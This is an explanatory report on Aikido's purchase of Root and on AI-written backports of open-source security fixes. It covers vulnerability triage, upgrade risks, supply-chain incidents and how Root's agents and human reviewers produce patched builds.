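# Aikido's purchase of Root and AI patching of open-source software

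## The purchase, the two companies and the basic terms

On 30 June 2026 Aikido Security, a software-security company from Ghent, Belgium, announced that it had bought Root, a startup that repairs known security flaws in open-source software. Open-source packages are reusable code that their authors publish under a free licence, and almost every application contains some. Developers usually fix a flaw in a package by moving to a newer release, which may not work with an application written for the old one. Root repairs the release that the customer already runs, and changes only what is necessary to fix the flaw. AI agents write the repairs and a human reviewer approves them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aikido acquires Root to patch open-source software without forced upgrades* (2026). These agents are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor and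 a test runner.

Aikido launched two products with the purchase. Aikido Libraries supplies repaired copies of the packages that programmers build into their applications. Aikido Images does the same for container images, the packaged file systems in which many applications run. Both were already available to all Aikido customers at the time of the announcement, according to manda.be's *Aikido acquires Root to revolutionize open source supply chain security*, which called them "vulnerability-free" replacements. That description is too strong, because a copy may still contain other flaws after the supplier has repaired the catalogued ones. In December 2026, the menu on Aikido's website listed the products as "CVE-Free Libraries" and "Hardened Images". "CVE-Free" is more accurate, since CVEs are catalogued flaws.

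Aikido did not disclose the price, but Calcalist estimated it at $70 million to $100 million in *Cyber unicorn Aikido acquires Israeli startup Root for $70-$100 million*. Aikido promised to give some of its fixes back to the projects that maintain the code.

### Aikido

Aikido, founded in 2022, sells a platform that combines security tools for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *Aikido Security raises $60M round at $1B valuation to unify application security* (2026) listed several of these tools, which check source code for mistakes, test running applications, check their open-source packages and look for passwords left in the code. The company opened a US headquarters in Chicago in May 2026.

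At the time of the purchase, Aikido said more than 100,000 teams used its platform, including the Premier League, Revolut and SoundCloud. *Cyber bonanza* (Riley, 2026) reported that by December the company had more than 200,000 teams and 400 employees. The count of teams is Aikido's own, and they are not necessarily paying customers, since anyone can start using the platform for free.

Root was the latest of several acquisitions. During 2025 Aikido had bought Trag, which reviews code with AI, and two companies, Allseek and Haicker, whose software attacks a customer's systems to find ways in. Those three companies' products mostly find problems, while Root's fixes them. In a December statement that Riley quoted, Willem Delbare, Aikido's co-founder and chief executive, argued that AI has made flaws easy to find, for attackers as well as defenders, and that "the bottleneck is getting fixes into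 production."

### Root, formerly Slim.AI

Root began in 2020 as Slim.AI, with a different product. Kyle Quest had created DockerSlim, later renamed Slim Toolkit, in 2016 as a free tool that makes container images smaller. He and John Amaral, a former head of product for cloud security at Cisco, built a company on the tool and announced the company in January 2021 with the press release *Founded by the DockerSlim Creator, Slim.ai Launches to Help Developers* (2021). Quest was chief technology officer and Amaral was chief executive.

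The list of founders had changed by the time of the sale. Calcalist names Benji Kalman, Mickey Gordon, Ian Riopel and John Amaral. Only Amaral appears in both lists, so the four are best understood as the founders of Root in its present form. Riopel, who had worked at Cisco, CloudLock and Rapid7, was Root's chief executive when Aikido bought it. According to Wein's *Root* (2024), an entry in an Israeli startup directory, Amaral had become chief technology officer, Kalman ran engineering and Gordon ran product.

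The same entry gives 2023 as the founding year, which cannot be right because the company raised money in January 2021. The entry also gives an Israeli company number, so 2023 may be the year the Israeli branch registered.

Slimming could not repair flaws in the files an application needed, which largely explains the change of business. An ordinary container image holds a good deal of software that the application never uses. Slim.AI's tools examined the image, both at rest and while the application ran, and removed the unneeded files along with any flaws in them. In August 2022 the company added a report that showed customers how many vulnerabilities slimming had removed and which ones remained (SiliconANGLE, 2022).

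The average public container had 287 vulnerabilities, about 30% of them high or critical, according to Slim.AI research cited in the Open Source Initiative's *Containers can be safer with Open Source*. In the company's survey, 88% of developers said removing vulnerabilities was challenging. Slim.AI had a product to sell to those developers, so the survey is not neutral, but it does show what problem the company thought its customers had.

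In 2025 Slim.AI renamed itself Root and began selling patches, first for container images and then for the packages inside applications. According to *Root*, by the analyst firm Intellyx, a developer who fetches a package from Root receives a copy that the company's agents have already patched.

Root was an American company with most of its staff in Israel, though reports differ on whether it was Israeli. Calcalist's headline and Open Source For You's *Aikido Security Acquires Root To Enable In-Place Open-Source Patching* (2026) both call it Israeli. According to the current version of The Next Web's *Aikido buys Root to patch open source with AI* (2026), Root had its headquarters in Boston, and about 15 of its 25 or so employees worked in Tel Aviv, where the company ran a development centre. The company's own records favour Boston. Slim.AI announced itself from Boxborough, Massachusetts,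 Root issued its press releases from Boston, and Wein lists offices in both Boston and Tel Aviv.

Aikido plans to open its own development centre in Israel and hire more people there. Calcalist reported that the centre would absorb all 25 of Root's employees, although about ten of them worked outside Tel Aviv.

### The partnership of 2025

In July 2025, before the purchase, Root announced that Aikido would offer its customers Root's repaired base images. A base image is the ready-made bottom layer of a container image, usually a small Linux system, on which a programmer puts the application. The offer covered the Linux systems Debian, Ubuntu, Rocky and Alpine.

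Aikido already scanned its customers' containers, and its AutoFix function proposed newer base images. Under the partnership, AutoFix also proposed Root's repaired copy of the customer's existing image if a scan found a critical or high-severity flaw that the customer could not safely clear by upgrading. The proposal came as a pull request, a suggested change to the code that a programmer can accept or refuse. In Aikido's example, the repaired image cleared 75 issues and the latest official image cleared one. Aikido chose that example itself, and the difference between the two options will vary a lot from image to image.

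Coverage of the purchase in 2026 reported that BigID, a data-security company, had used Root to clear more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, over 300 of them high or critical, from six production images in two weeks. The same figures appeared in Root's July 2025 release. They describe Root's older business of repairing container images, so they are not evidence about Aikido Libraries, the newer part of what Aikido bought.

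### The basic terms, in one small application

Suppose a bakery takes orders through a website. One programmer built the site in JavaScript, mostly from code other people wrote. The columns, buttons and menus come from Bootstrap, a real and widely used open-source package. The order form comes from an invented package called order-form. Bootstrap and order-form are the site's direct dependencies, which means the programmer chose them and requested them by name.

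Order-form uses another invented package, date-reader, to interpret phrases like "next Friday", so the installation program fetches that one too. Date-reader is a transitive dependency. The bakery's programmer may never have heard of it, but its code runs on the bakery's server, so a flaw in it is also a flaw in the bakery's software.

The programmer's list of packages can allow a range of versions, such as any Bootstrap release from 3.4.1 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. At the first installation, the program picks an exact release of every package, including transitive ones, and records its choices in a lockfile. Later installations follow the lockfile, so the site gets the same code on the programmer's laptop and on the server. Bootstrap is now pinned to version 3.4.1. Pinning protects the bakery from unexpected changes, but it also means that repairs are not installed automatically.

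Under a convention called semantic versioning, the three parts of a number like 3.4.1 are the major version, the minor version and the patch. Upstream, meaning the original project and the people who maintain it, promises users a particular kind of change depending on which part it raises. The first two releases in this table are hypothetical, since Bootstrap never published them.

| Next release | What upstream promises | What the bakery should expect |
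|---|---|---|
| 3.4.2 | Bug fixes only; code written for 3.4.1 still works | Install it and run the usual tests |
| 3.5.0 | New features; code written for 3.4.1 still works | The same, with more new code to trust |
| 4.0.0 | Old features may change or disappear | Read the migration notes and rewrite some pages |

Maintainers keep this promise by hand and sometimes get it wrong. Even a correct bug fix can break an application that depends on the bug.

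Suppose somebody finds a security flaw in Bootstrap. Once the flaw is public, it gets a CVE number, which identifies its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE-2025-1647 is a real one for this package. A scanner, a tool that compares an application's packages with the catalogue, reports that the bakery's site contains a vulnerable version. The report does not establish that an attacker could use the flaw against this site, because that depends on how the site uses Bootstrap.

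The bakery could upgrade, that is, install a newer official release, but it would have to move to version 4 or later, because the Bootstrap project stopped maintaining the 3 series in 2019 and no official 3.4.2 is coming. Version 4 dropped the "panel", the bordered box where the bakery shows its daily specials, and rebuilt the column system. These are breaking changes, meaning that the site worked with the old release but fails, or at least looks wrong, with the new one. Somebody would have to rewrite and test the pages to fix a flaw that may be a few lines long.

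A backport avoids the rewriting by adapting the security fix from a newer release to the old one, so 3.4.1 gets the fix and keeps its panels. In *According to Root.io, your security backlog is a problem* (2026), an interview with Root investor Insight Partners, Riopel describes this as patching only the lines responsible for the vulnerability and leaving the rest of the application unchanged. Linux distributions have backported fixes manually for decades, since long before Root existed.

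The supplier then rebuilds the package with the backport and publishes this patched build under a slightly longer version number. For CVE-2025-1647, *ROOT-APP-NPM-CVE-2025-1647*, an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerable and repaired versions, lists 3.4.1-root.io.1 and 3.4.1-aikido.1. The start of the number identifies the official release the supplier worked from, and the ending marks a build that the upstream maintainers don't vouch for. Bootstrap's maintainers are responsible for 3.4.1, but the promise that 3.4.1-aikido.1 still behaves the same way comes from Aikido.

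Besides the packages inside the application, the bakery's site needs a program to run its JavaScript, and that program needs an operating system's files. The programmer puts all of this into one container image, starting from a base image of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Debian's files also come in packages with their own version numbers and CVEs, so the programmer faces the same dilemma with them.

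Sharma's *Harden Your Containers with Aikido x Root* describes a real case from 2025. CVE-2025-4373 is a flaw in GLib, a library of basic functions that many Linux programs share. Debian had fixed it in the Trixie and Sid releases but not in the older Bookworm. A bakery whose site ran on Bookworm could wait for Debian, move the whole site to a newer system, or use what Aikido was selling, a copy of the Bookworm image with a repaired GLib. To use that copy, the programmer changes the line in the build instructions that names the base image. This changes neither the lockfile nor the vulnerable Bootstrap, which needs its own patched build.

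## Deciding whether to upgrade, patch the old version or wait

A scanner may list dozens of CVEs for the bakery's site, and hundreds for a larger company's software. For each one, the team needs to know whether its application uses the flawed code, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether upstream has released a fix, and what else the upgrade would change. The team can use the first two answers to decide how soon to act and the other two to decide what to do.

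### Does the application use the flawed code?

Suppose Bootstrap has a flaw in its code for pop-up hints, and the bakery's pages don't use any. The site contains the flawed code but never runs it. Security engineers call a flaw reachable if a chain of function calls leads from the application's own code to the flawed function. A reachability tool starts with the functions that the application calls, lists the functions those call in turn, and continues through the transitive dependencies until it finds the flawed function or has no more calls to follow.

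A tool that reads the code before it runs can miss some function calls, because JavaScript and Python programs sometimes choose which function to call only while they are running. It can also find a chain of calls that no attacker could use, for example because the flawed function only reads a file that the team wrote itself. An unreachable flaw can usually wait, but somebody should check it again when the application changes.

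A lot of library code goes unused. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies, many of them about Maven, the main package system for Java. In one, Keshani and colleagues found that other libraries never call 87% of the public methods in Maven packages. That figure leaves out calls from finished applications, and researchers probably look hardest for flaws in widely used code, so it doesn't show that 87% of flaws are harmless. Another study in the review found that 61% of Maven packages use functions from transitive dependencies they never declared, so a team that checks only its direct dependencies will miss a lot.

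### Are attackers exploiting it?

There is no sign that attackers exploit most flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. A separate count, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. According to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

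*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) calculates the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck first listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in the same months. Many of the 495 were old flaws, so the figure is not the chance that a new CVE will ever be exploited. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately does not divide the two counts. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of CVEs without any change in what attackers do.

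The ratio of exploited flaws to CVEs has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, but the number of exploited flaws has not fallen. In the first half of 2026, it rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose 45%. A third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems such as WordPress, so the rate for a JavaScript or Java library could be quite different. For a long list of CVEs, one or two in a hundred is still a reasonable rough guess at how many are exploited.

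VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. For 28.96% of them, the evidence dated from the day of CVE publication or earlier. Some reports of Aikido's purchase applied this fraction to all vulnerabilities, as does the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). The fraction represents 256 flaws, about half a percent of the year's CVEs. Root's *2026 Shift Out Benchmark Report* (2025) correctly gives its own figure, 32.1%, as a share of known exploited flaws.

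The CVE publication date also only approximates the disclosure date, because some flaws appear in a public advisory first. Garrity notes that not all of these cases were zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix exists.

In the first half of 2026 the proportion fell to 23.43%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full split for the 495 flaws:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws |
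|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 |
| More than a year after | 148 |

No supplier can patch a flaw in time to stop an attack that comes before disclosure, but a quick patch still protects everyone the attackers have not yet reached. Patching quickly makes the clearest difference for the 75 flaws that attackers first used within a month of disclosure. A team that always took a month to patch would still have fixed the 304 flaws in the last two rows before attackers used them. That margin may be shrinking, since the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

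Most teams consult a catalogue to find out whether attackers are using a particular flaw. The best known belongs to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which added 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck added 884 to its own catalogue. VulnCheck has a commercial reason to point out the gap, but its researchers have a good recent example. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers running OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. Attackers began exploiting five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers on 8 November 2026. Almost four weeks later, CISA's catalogue contained no OpenEMR flaws.

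Proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs or inputs that show a flaw can be triggered, are weak evidence in the other direction. VulnCheck's staff review thousands of them a year. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that AI-written fakes are now common for well-known flaws. Staff most often reject a posted "exploit" because it contains no exploit code.

### Is there a fix, and what would the upgrade change?

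If the project's maintainers have fixed the flaw in the release series the application already uses, the team should normally install the fixed release. Bootstrap 3 is harder because the only official fix is to upgrade to a new major version. Some flaws have no official fix in any version.

Delbare's case for buying Root depends on how much trouble upgrades cause. Companies can "upgrade and likely break your application", as he put it in a statement Calcalist published, or move to a supplier's locked-down replacement. Researchers have measured how often upgrades break things, and their results show that "likely" is too strong for a single upgrade.

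Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, studied npm, the package system for JavaScript. They drew 384 packages at random from about 410,000 that had tests and a public repository. For each release of a package, they worked out which versions of its dependencies npm would have installed at the time, ran the package's tests if a dependency had changed, and examined the failures by hand. Minor and patch updates, which are supposed to be safe, had broken 11.7% of the packages at some point and 13.9% of their releases. Minor and patch releases each accounted for about 44% of all the breaks. When the dependency's maintainers fixed the break, they took a median of seven days. Otherwise recovery took about 134 days.

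Those rates describe packages and their releases, each with several dependencies, so they do not give the chance that a single upgrade will cause trouble. A Maven study by Jayasuriya and colleagues comes closer. It looked for incompatible changes in library code that the dependent package actually used, and it covered more than 142,000 direct dependencies of more than 18,000 packages, according to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024). In that study, moving to the latest version caused such a break in 11.58% of cases, and moving up one version did so in 4.35%, according to Chen and colleagues.

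In another Maven study in the catalogue, which sampled 30,548 dependencies, only 2.30% of upgrades made the dependent package's tests fail. This is better read as a minimum for the share of upgrades that break something, since tests only catch changes in the behaviour they check.

Delbare's case is stronger when a team has many upgrades to do. If each of ten upgrades had an independent 11.58% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one break would be 71%. If each had a 4.35% chance, it would be 36%. Real upgrades are not independent, but an application with a hundred outdated dependencies will almost certainly hit a few breaks when it moves to the latest versions, and nobody knows beforehand which upgrades will cause them. Version numbers are not a reliable guide, since about one in five minor and patch releases in Maven makes an incompatible change to the library's public interface.

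This uncertainty helps explain why teams put off upgrades. In Root's survey of 160 senior security decision-makers, 66% said they routinely defer fixes because patching would break their builds. An outside research firm ran the survey, but Root sells a product meant to solve this problem. The figure also reflects respondents' caution, not how often patching actually breaks builds.

The typical break is small, at least when the compiler catches it. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) covers 157 Maven updates that stopped an application from compiling, of which 91 were major, 63 minor and three patches. Major updates caused a median of five compilation errors and minor ones a median of two, though the worst case had 100. Changes in behaviour are harder to deal with because the application still compiles but then does the wrong thing.

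In that study, AI agents write rules that repair the application after the upgrade. *DepRepair* (2026) describes another system that does this, using a language model to turn upstream changes into migration rules and then into a patch for the application. Both approaches compete with Root's. If AI can cheaply adapt the bakery's pages to Bootstrap 4, the bakery has less reason to pay somebody to maintain Bootstrap 3.

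### When the new release is the danger

An upgrade can also bring in malware. On 31 March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to publish malicious versions of axios, a very popular npm package for sending web requests. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new versions brought in an extra dependency, which installed a program that gave the attackers remote access to the computer. Other maintainers were targeted too. Datadog's *Axios compromised, unpatchable Kubernetes vulns, and all things AI security* (2026) mentions a coordinated campaign to trick the maintainers of important JavaScript packages.

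An attacker compromised keyv, a data-storage package, on 4 August 2026. According to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attacker took over the maintainer's account on GitHub, which hosts the project's source code, and put malware into keyv and eight related packages. The malware was a variant of Shai-Hulud, which had compromised more than 700 npm packages in November 2025. Shai-Hulud ran during installation, so a developer could infect a computer without starting the application.

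Pinning keeps a malicious new release of axios out of an application until somebody changes the lockfile. SiliconANGLE's *How to combat the new threats in open-source libraries* (2026) recommends pinning partly because it gives a company days or weeks to assess a new release.

A cooldown makes that delay a rule, so the update tool ignores any release younger than a set age. This gives others time to find malware first, and they often find it quickly. A malicious version of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager, was on npm for less than two hours. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, gained a cooldown setting in July 2025, and npm and several other package managers now have one too. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues examined had adopted Dependabot's cooldown. Of the configurations that set a general delay,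 64.3% used seven days.

Security fixes also arrive as new releases, so a cooldown that covers every update delays them for a week. That delay is risky because attackers can learn where the flaw is from the fix upstream has published.

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws that were attacked within 31 days of publication, out of roughly 35,000 CVEs (a total inferred from 495 being 1.4% of it). The true number is probably higher, because evidence of attacks sometimes surfaces late, but for the great majority of flaws a week's delay adds little risk. A team can therefore compromise by keeping the cooldown as its normal rule and waiving it for a flaw that attackers are already using, or could easily use against an exposed system. When the team waives it, someone should read the changes between the old release and the new one before installing it, which takes minutes for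 a small patch release but is impractical for a large major one.

Backports avoid part of this conflict because they leave out upstream's other recent changes. Root cites Shai-Hulud to argue that companies need a fix that does not depend on the latest release being safe. This is a sound argument about upstream releases, but a patched build is also a new release, from a different publisher whose account an attacker could also take over. Fewer people install 3.4.1-aikido.1 than a popular official release, so fewer would notice a problem, and waiting a week for others to find it probably works less well.

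### The available responses

**Upgrading** is the best long-term choice when the team has the capacity for it. The application gets every other fix since the old release and stays on a series that upstream still maintains. Small, frequent upgrades are also probably safer individually, judging by the difference between 4.35% and 11.58% in the Maven study, but they mean more upgrades in total.

**Backporting** makes sense when the official fix for a serious flaw comes only in a release that would break the application. The team can write the backport itself, or get it from a Linux distribution or a commercial supplier. It still has to trust that the patch is correct, including when an AI agent wrote it. The application also stays on the old series, so the next flaw will need another backport. A bakery that uses patched builds of Bootstrap 3 for five years will still have to move to a newer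 version eventually.

**Replacing the package** makes sense when its maintainers have abandoned it, or when it does so little that another package can do its job. The bakery could swap date-reader for a maintained alternative in an afternoon, if order-form allowed it, but replacing Bootstrap would mean redesigning the site. If the application doesn't use the package, deleting it is better than patching it.

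**A temporary mitigation** blocks the attack but leaves the flaw in place. The team might switch off the vulnerable feature, filter out dangerous requests, or disconnect the system from the internet. This is often the team's only option on the first day, particularly when no fix exists. Mitigations need an end date because a later change to the settings can undo them without anyone noticing.

**Accepting the risk** is reasonable for a flaw in code that never runs, or on a machine attackers cannot reach. The team should write down its reason and what would change its mind, such as a report of attacks, so that people can later tell it made a decision and didn't just forget.

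### Fixing everything or ranking first

Mickey Gordon and Benji Kalman, two of Root's founders, think the industry spends too much effort choosing which of these flaws to fix. In a joint statement to Calcalist, they said "we should simply fix them" in the versions that organisations already run.

US government policy goes the other way. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists the four questions that set the deadline:

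- Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The deadline is three days for the most dangerous combinations of answers, while the least dangerous can wait for the system's next major upgrade or rebuild. The four questions don't cover reachability, so a team that can assess it has another way to shorten the list. Under the previous rules, every flaw in the catalogue had roughly the same two-week deadline, according to Automox, which sells patching software.

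CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. These figures are a good reason to rank vulnerabilities, because an agency that treated them all alike would spend most of its effort on flaws that could have waited, and might reach the urgent 1% late.

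The same article reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to finish was 43 days. Organisations already knew these flaws were priorities, so Gordon and Kalman are right that making repairs is itself a bottleneck. Ranking flaws also relies on evidence that can arrive too late, as with OpenEMR. And some customers and auditors will object to an open CVE whether or not the application can reach the vulnerable code.

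Much of the dispute depends on how long a fix takes. Suppose that assessing a flaw takes 15 minutes and that 60% of flaws need no separate work. For 100 flaws, the team spends 25 hours on assessment and avoids 60 fixes. Ranking flaws first then saves time only if a fix takes more than 25 minutes. Moving to a new major version of Bootstrap takes far longer than that. Installing a patched build might take less if it needs no code changes and the tests run automatically, and one rebuild of a container image can deliver dozens of patches.

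The founders' rule is sensible where a good patched build exists and installing it is routine. It can't cover flaws that have no fix, and it doesn't help a team decide what to install first. It also depends on the patches being safe. If the application can never reach the flawed code, even a small chance that the patch breaks something may outweigh the benefit.

### Sorting 400 open CVEs

Suppose the bakery's site has grown into an ordering service for several hundred shops. A small team runs it, and the scanner lists 400 open CVEs. The numbers here are illustrative, but the number of flaws under attack, about six in 400, is based on VulnCheck's figure of 1.4%.

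The team first runs a reachability tool. It finds 100 flaws in code that the service uses and 240 in code that it doesn't, such as programs in the base image that never run. The results for the remaining 60 are inconclusive, so the team treats them as reachable. The team then checks all 400 against the catalogues of exploited flaws, including the 240 in case the tool was wrong about them. Finally, it looks up the official fixes for the 160 flaws that are reachable or might be.

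| Group | CVEs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable or unclear, under attack | 4 | Mitigate today, fix within three days, waive the cooldown |
| Reachable or unclear, fix available in the same major version | 90 | Upgrade in weekly batches after a seven-day cooldown |
| Reachable or unclear, fix only in a later major version | 46 | Install a backport and plan the upgrade |
| Reachable or unclear, no official fix | 20 | Mitigate, replace the package or accept the risk until a set date |
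| Apparently unused, under attack | 2 | Delete the package or patch it this week |
| Apparently unused, not under attack | 238 | Leave until the next scheduled rebuild |

The 90 flaws in the second row need fewer than 90 upgrades, because one release often fixes several. If the flaws are in 30 packages, the Maven rates suggest that one to four of the upgrades will break something. The team can handle that with ordinary testing, so it has little reason to buy patched builds for these flaws.

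Patched builds are most useful for the 46 flaws whose official fix requires a new major version. If those flaws are in 15 packages, the team has 15 migrations to do, and some could take weeks. Patched builds let the team spread that work over a year or two, starting with the packages that upstream has stopped maintaining.

A team that followed the founders' advice would handle the first row the same way, then install every patched build it could get, including those for unused code. If a supplier covered 300 of the 400, a few rebuilds would shrink the scanner's list to 100, which the team would still have to rank. The team would have to test more changes, but it would no longer depend on the reachability tool for most of its decisions.

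The sorting goes out of date. A flaw can move from the last row to the first if attackers start using it and a programmer adds a feature that calls the flawed code. The team should compare its list with the catalogues every day, which a script can do, and repeat the reachability check with each release of its own software.

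## How Root's AI agents write a backport

Root's agents follow roughly the same steps as an engineer who writes a backport by hand, and the same things make the job hard for both.

### Backporting by hand

An engineer at Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux with long-term support, has described backporting fixes for binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. The engineer sets up a machine with the old version and tries to trigger the bug there, to learn which versions contain it and what sets it off. The engineer then finds a fix in a newer version, adapts it to the old code, builds the package and confirms on the same machine that the bug is gone. Before submitting the change for review, the engineer also rebuilds any packages that rely on this one, or at least warns their maintainers. GitLab's handbook lists similar steps, in which engineers may have to remove side effects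 several times.

Deciding what belongs to the fix is often the hardest step. Suppose the bakery's site uses date-reader 1.4, and anyone can freeze the server by typing a very long date into the order form. The library's maintainers fix this in version 2.0 with a commit, a recorded set of changes to the code. The commit rejects text longer than 200 characters, but it also adds support for French dates and renames the function "read" to "parseDate". The bakery needs only the length limit. Real commits can be much harder to divide, because the security change may rely on the other changes. Root's *Vibe Coding a Backport*, a free workshop that teaches programmers to write backports with an AI code editor, describes separating the fix from the other changes as "judgment-heavy and easy to get wrong".

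Git, the program most projects use to record changes, can try to copy the chosen lines into 1.4 automatically. It finds the place by looking for the lines around the change. In 1.4 those lines still contain the old function name, so Git may report a conflict. The engineer then has to add the limit by hand, which is tedious but not difficult. The job gets harder if the new code measures the phrase with a helper function that 1.4 lacks. The engineer can copy the helper as well, which brings in more new code, or write the check without it.

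Some of the worst mistakes cause no conflict. Suppose 1.4 has two functions that read dates, and the upstream developers merged them before fixing the flaw. The fix fits into one of the old functions and the package builds, but the other function is still vulnerable. Somebody has to understand the old code well enough to notice that the second function needs the fix too.

Root chose a very easy case for its workshop. Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, could reveal the login details of proxy servers in its logs. Upstream fixed this in version 2.11.1 by adding "proxy" and "proxies" to an existing list of field names to hide. The backport to 2.10.5 makes the same change in the same file. An agent that can make this change may still fail on the date-reader example.

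If upstream has no fix to backport, the Red Hat engineer writes one, gets upstream to accept it, and only then adapts it to the old version. This takes longer, but the people who know the code best review the fix first.

### Root's five stages

Root calls its system Agentic Vulnerability Remediation. Root's documentation divides the process into five stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What the system does | What comes out |
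|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and detect | New CVEs, upstream's commits, databases of exploits | Matches each flaw to the packages and images customers use | A list of packages to repair |
| Plan | The CVE and the exact package version | Finds upstream's fix and judges whether it suits the old version | A chosen type of repair |
| Apply the fix | The plan and the old source code | Writes a small change that removes the flaw | A diff, meaning a list of lines added and removed |
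| Test and validate | The patched package | Runs the package's tests and tries to trigger the flaw | A pass, or a patch that does not ship |
| Rebuild and deliver | The patch that passed | Builds the package, signs it and publishes it | A patched build with a record of its origin |

The first stage needs little judgment. If no active customer subscribes to the affected package or image, Root tracks the flaw but does not automatically start its agents. A new customer with an unusual old package may therefore find that no patch is ready.

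Most of the analysis happens in the second stage. *Agentic Vulnerability Remediation*, by Root's co-founder Amaral (2026), describes "Researcher" agents that download the upstream source code, study the fix in newer versions and decide whether a backport is feasible. *See Exactly How Root Fixes Every CVE* (Gordon, 2026) says the agents also search Root's own collection of known fixes, look up what Linux distributions have done, check for a public proof-of-concept exploit and score the complexity of the job. Root's backport rules require the analysis to establish whether the old code contains the flaw.

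In Root's workshop version of this research, the agent must download the complete source code of both the fixed release and the vulnerable release and compare them. The agent may not look up pieces of code through a web service instead. It then writes a file that recommends whether to go ahead. Root says the workshop distills three and a half years of its own work, though the commercial system may differ in detail.

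In the third stage, a "Workspace Downloader" agent fetches the exact version of the code and a "Complexity Analyzer" works out the scope of the change. A "Patcher" agent then writes the diff. If the package fails to build, the system tries again. Gordon describes the process as a loop of planning, acting, building and testing.

Under Root's rules, the patch should follow the conventions of the old code and contain nothing the fix does not need. The rules also require a record of "semantic gaps", which are differences between the old and new code that forced a redesign of the fix. The two date-reading functions in version 1.4 would be one such gap. A reviewer should probably read this part of the record first, because it covers where Root's patch departs from code that upstream maintainers have checked.

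After testing, Root builds the package and digitally signs it so customers can check that it came from Root. Customers can also open the diff, a written research report and a data file about the fix.

### Choosing between an update, an old patch and a new one

For system packages in a container image, Root starts with the repair that takes the least work. If the Linux distribution has already released a fixed package for that version of the system, Root installs it. Otherwise, it looks for a patch it has already made. If neither exists, Root puts the package in a queue, and its experts and agents prepare a patch "over the coming days". The customer's image receives that patch at its next scan.

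Debian had left the GLib flaw open in Bookworm, so a Bookworm image would have needed Root's patch, while a Trixie image would have received Debian's own package. Once Root had patched GLib for Bookworm, it could reuse the patch for every other customer with the same package. Root's *Deep Dive* presents this growing library of patches as a main benefit of the system.

A customer can get the distribution's own updates without Root, usually by running the system's update command while building the image. Some of the CVEs that Root clears from an image may need only those updates. Root's figures for BigID do not separate these CVEs from the ones that needed a new patch.

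For the packages inside an application, Root has the opposite preference and would rather backport the fix to the version the customer declared than install the maintainers' new release. It considers the new release if that contains a minimal, security-only fix, changes nothing that other code relies on, and falls within the range of versions the customer allows. The difference makes sense because a distribution's update is usually a backport already, while a new npm release often includes unrelated changes.

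Root prefers a backport when upstream has fixed the flaw in a newer release, the application cannot safely move to that release, and the fix "can be cleanly separated" from the other changes. The last condition is a significant limit, since customers most need help when the fix is mixed into a large rewrite.

Root's documents are inconsistent about flaws that upstream has not fixed. The instructions for container images say that Root's experts and agents will write a patch from scratch. But Root's list of vulnerability statuses marks such flaws "No Fix Available", which means Root watches for a fix and its delivery deadline does not start. Root's FAQ matches the list. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a usable fix could come from another source, such as a security advisory. It is still safer for customers to assume that Root will wait. In the earlier example of 400 open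 CVEs, a subscription would probably not close the 20 that had no official fix.

### Where people step in

Root's description of its staff's role has changed as the agents have taken over more of the work. In August 2025, Amaral wrote in *How Root Patches Actually Work* that Root's security engineers analysed each flaw and developed the fix. By February 2026, he was saying that agents wrote the patches, while people read the diff and the report, then approved the patch, asked for changes or rejected it. He stated that "we don't ship without human review".

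Less than three weeks later, Gordon gave a different account, in which an AI agent called the Security Analyst reviews every patch as the "final quality gate". It calls in a person if the patch is unusually complex, behaves oddly in rare cases or gets a low confidence score. Root's description of Patch Stream, a service that delivers patches for customers to build themselves, again includes approval by human reviewers, as does SiliconANGLE's report on the purchase.

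One possible explanation is that a person approves every patch after a brief look and studies only those the agent flags. If so, the system relies heavily on the agent to recognise its own mistakes, but an agent that has overlooked the second date-reading function has no reason to report low confidence.

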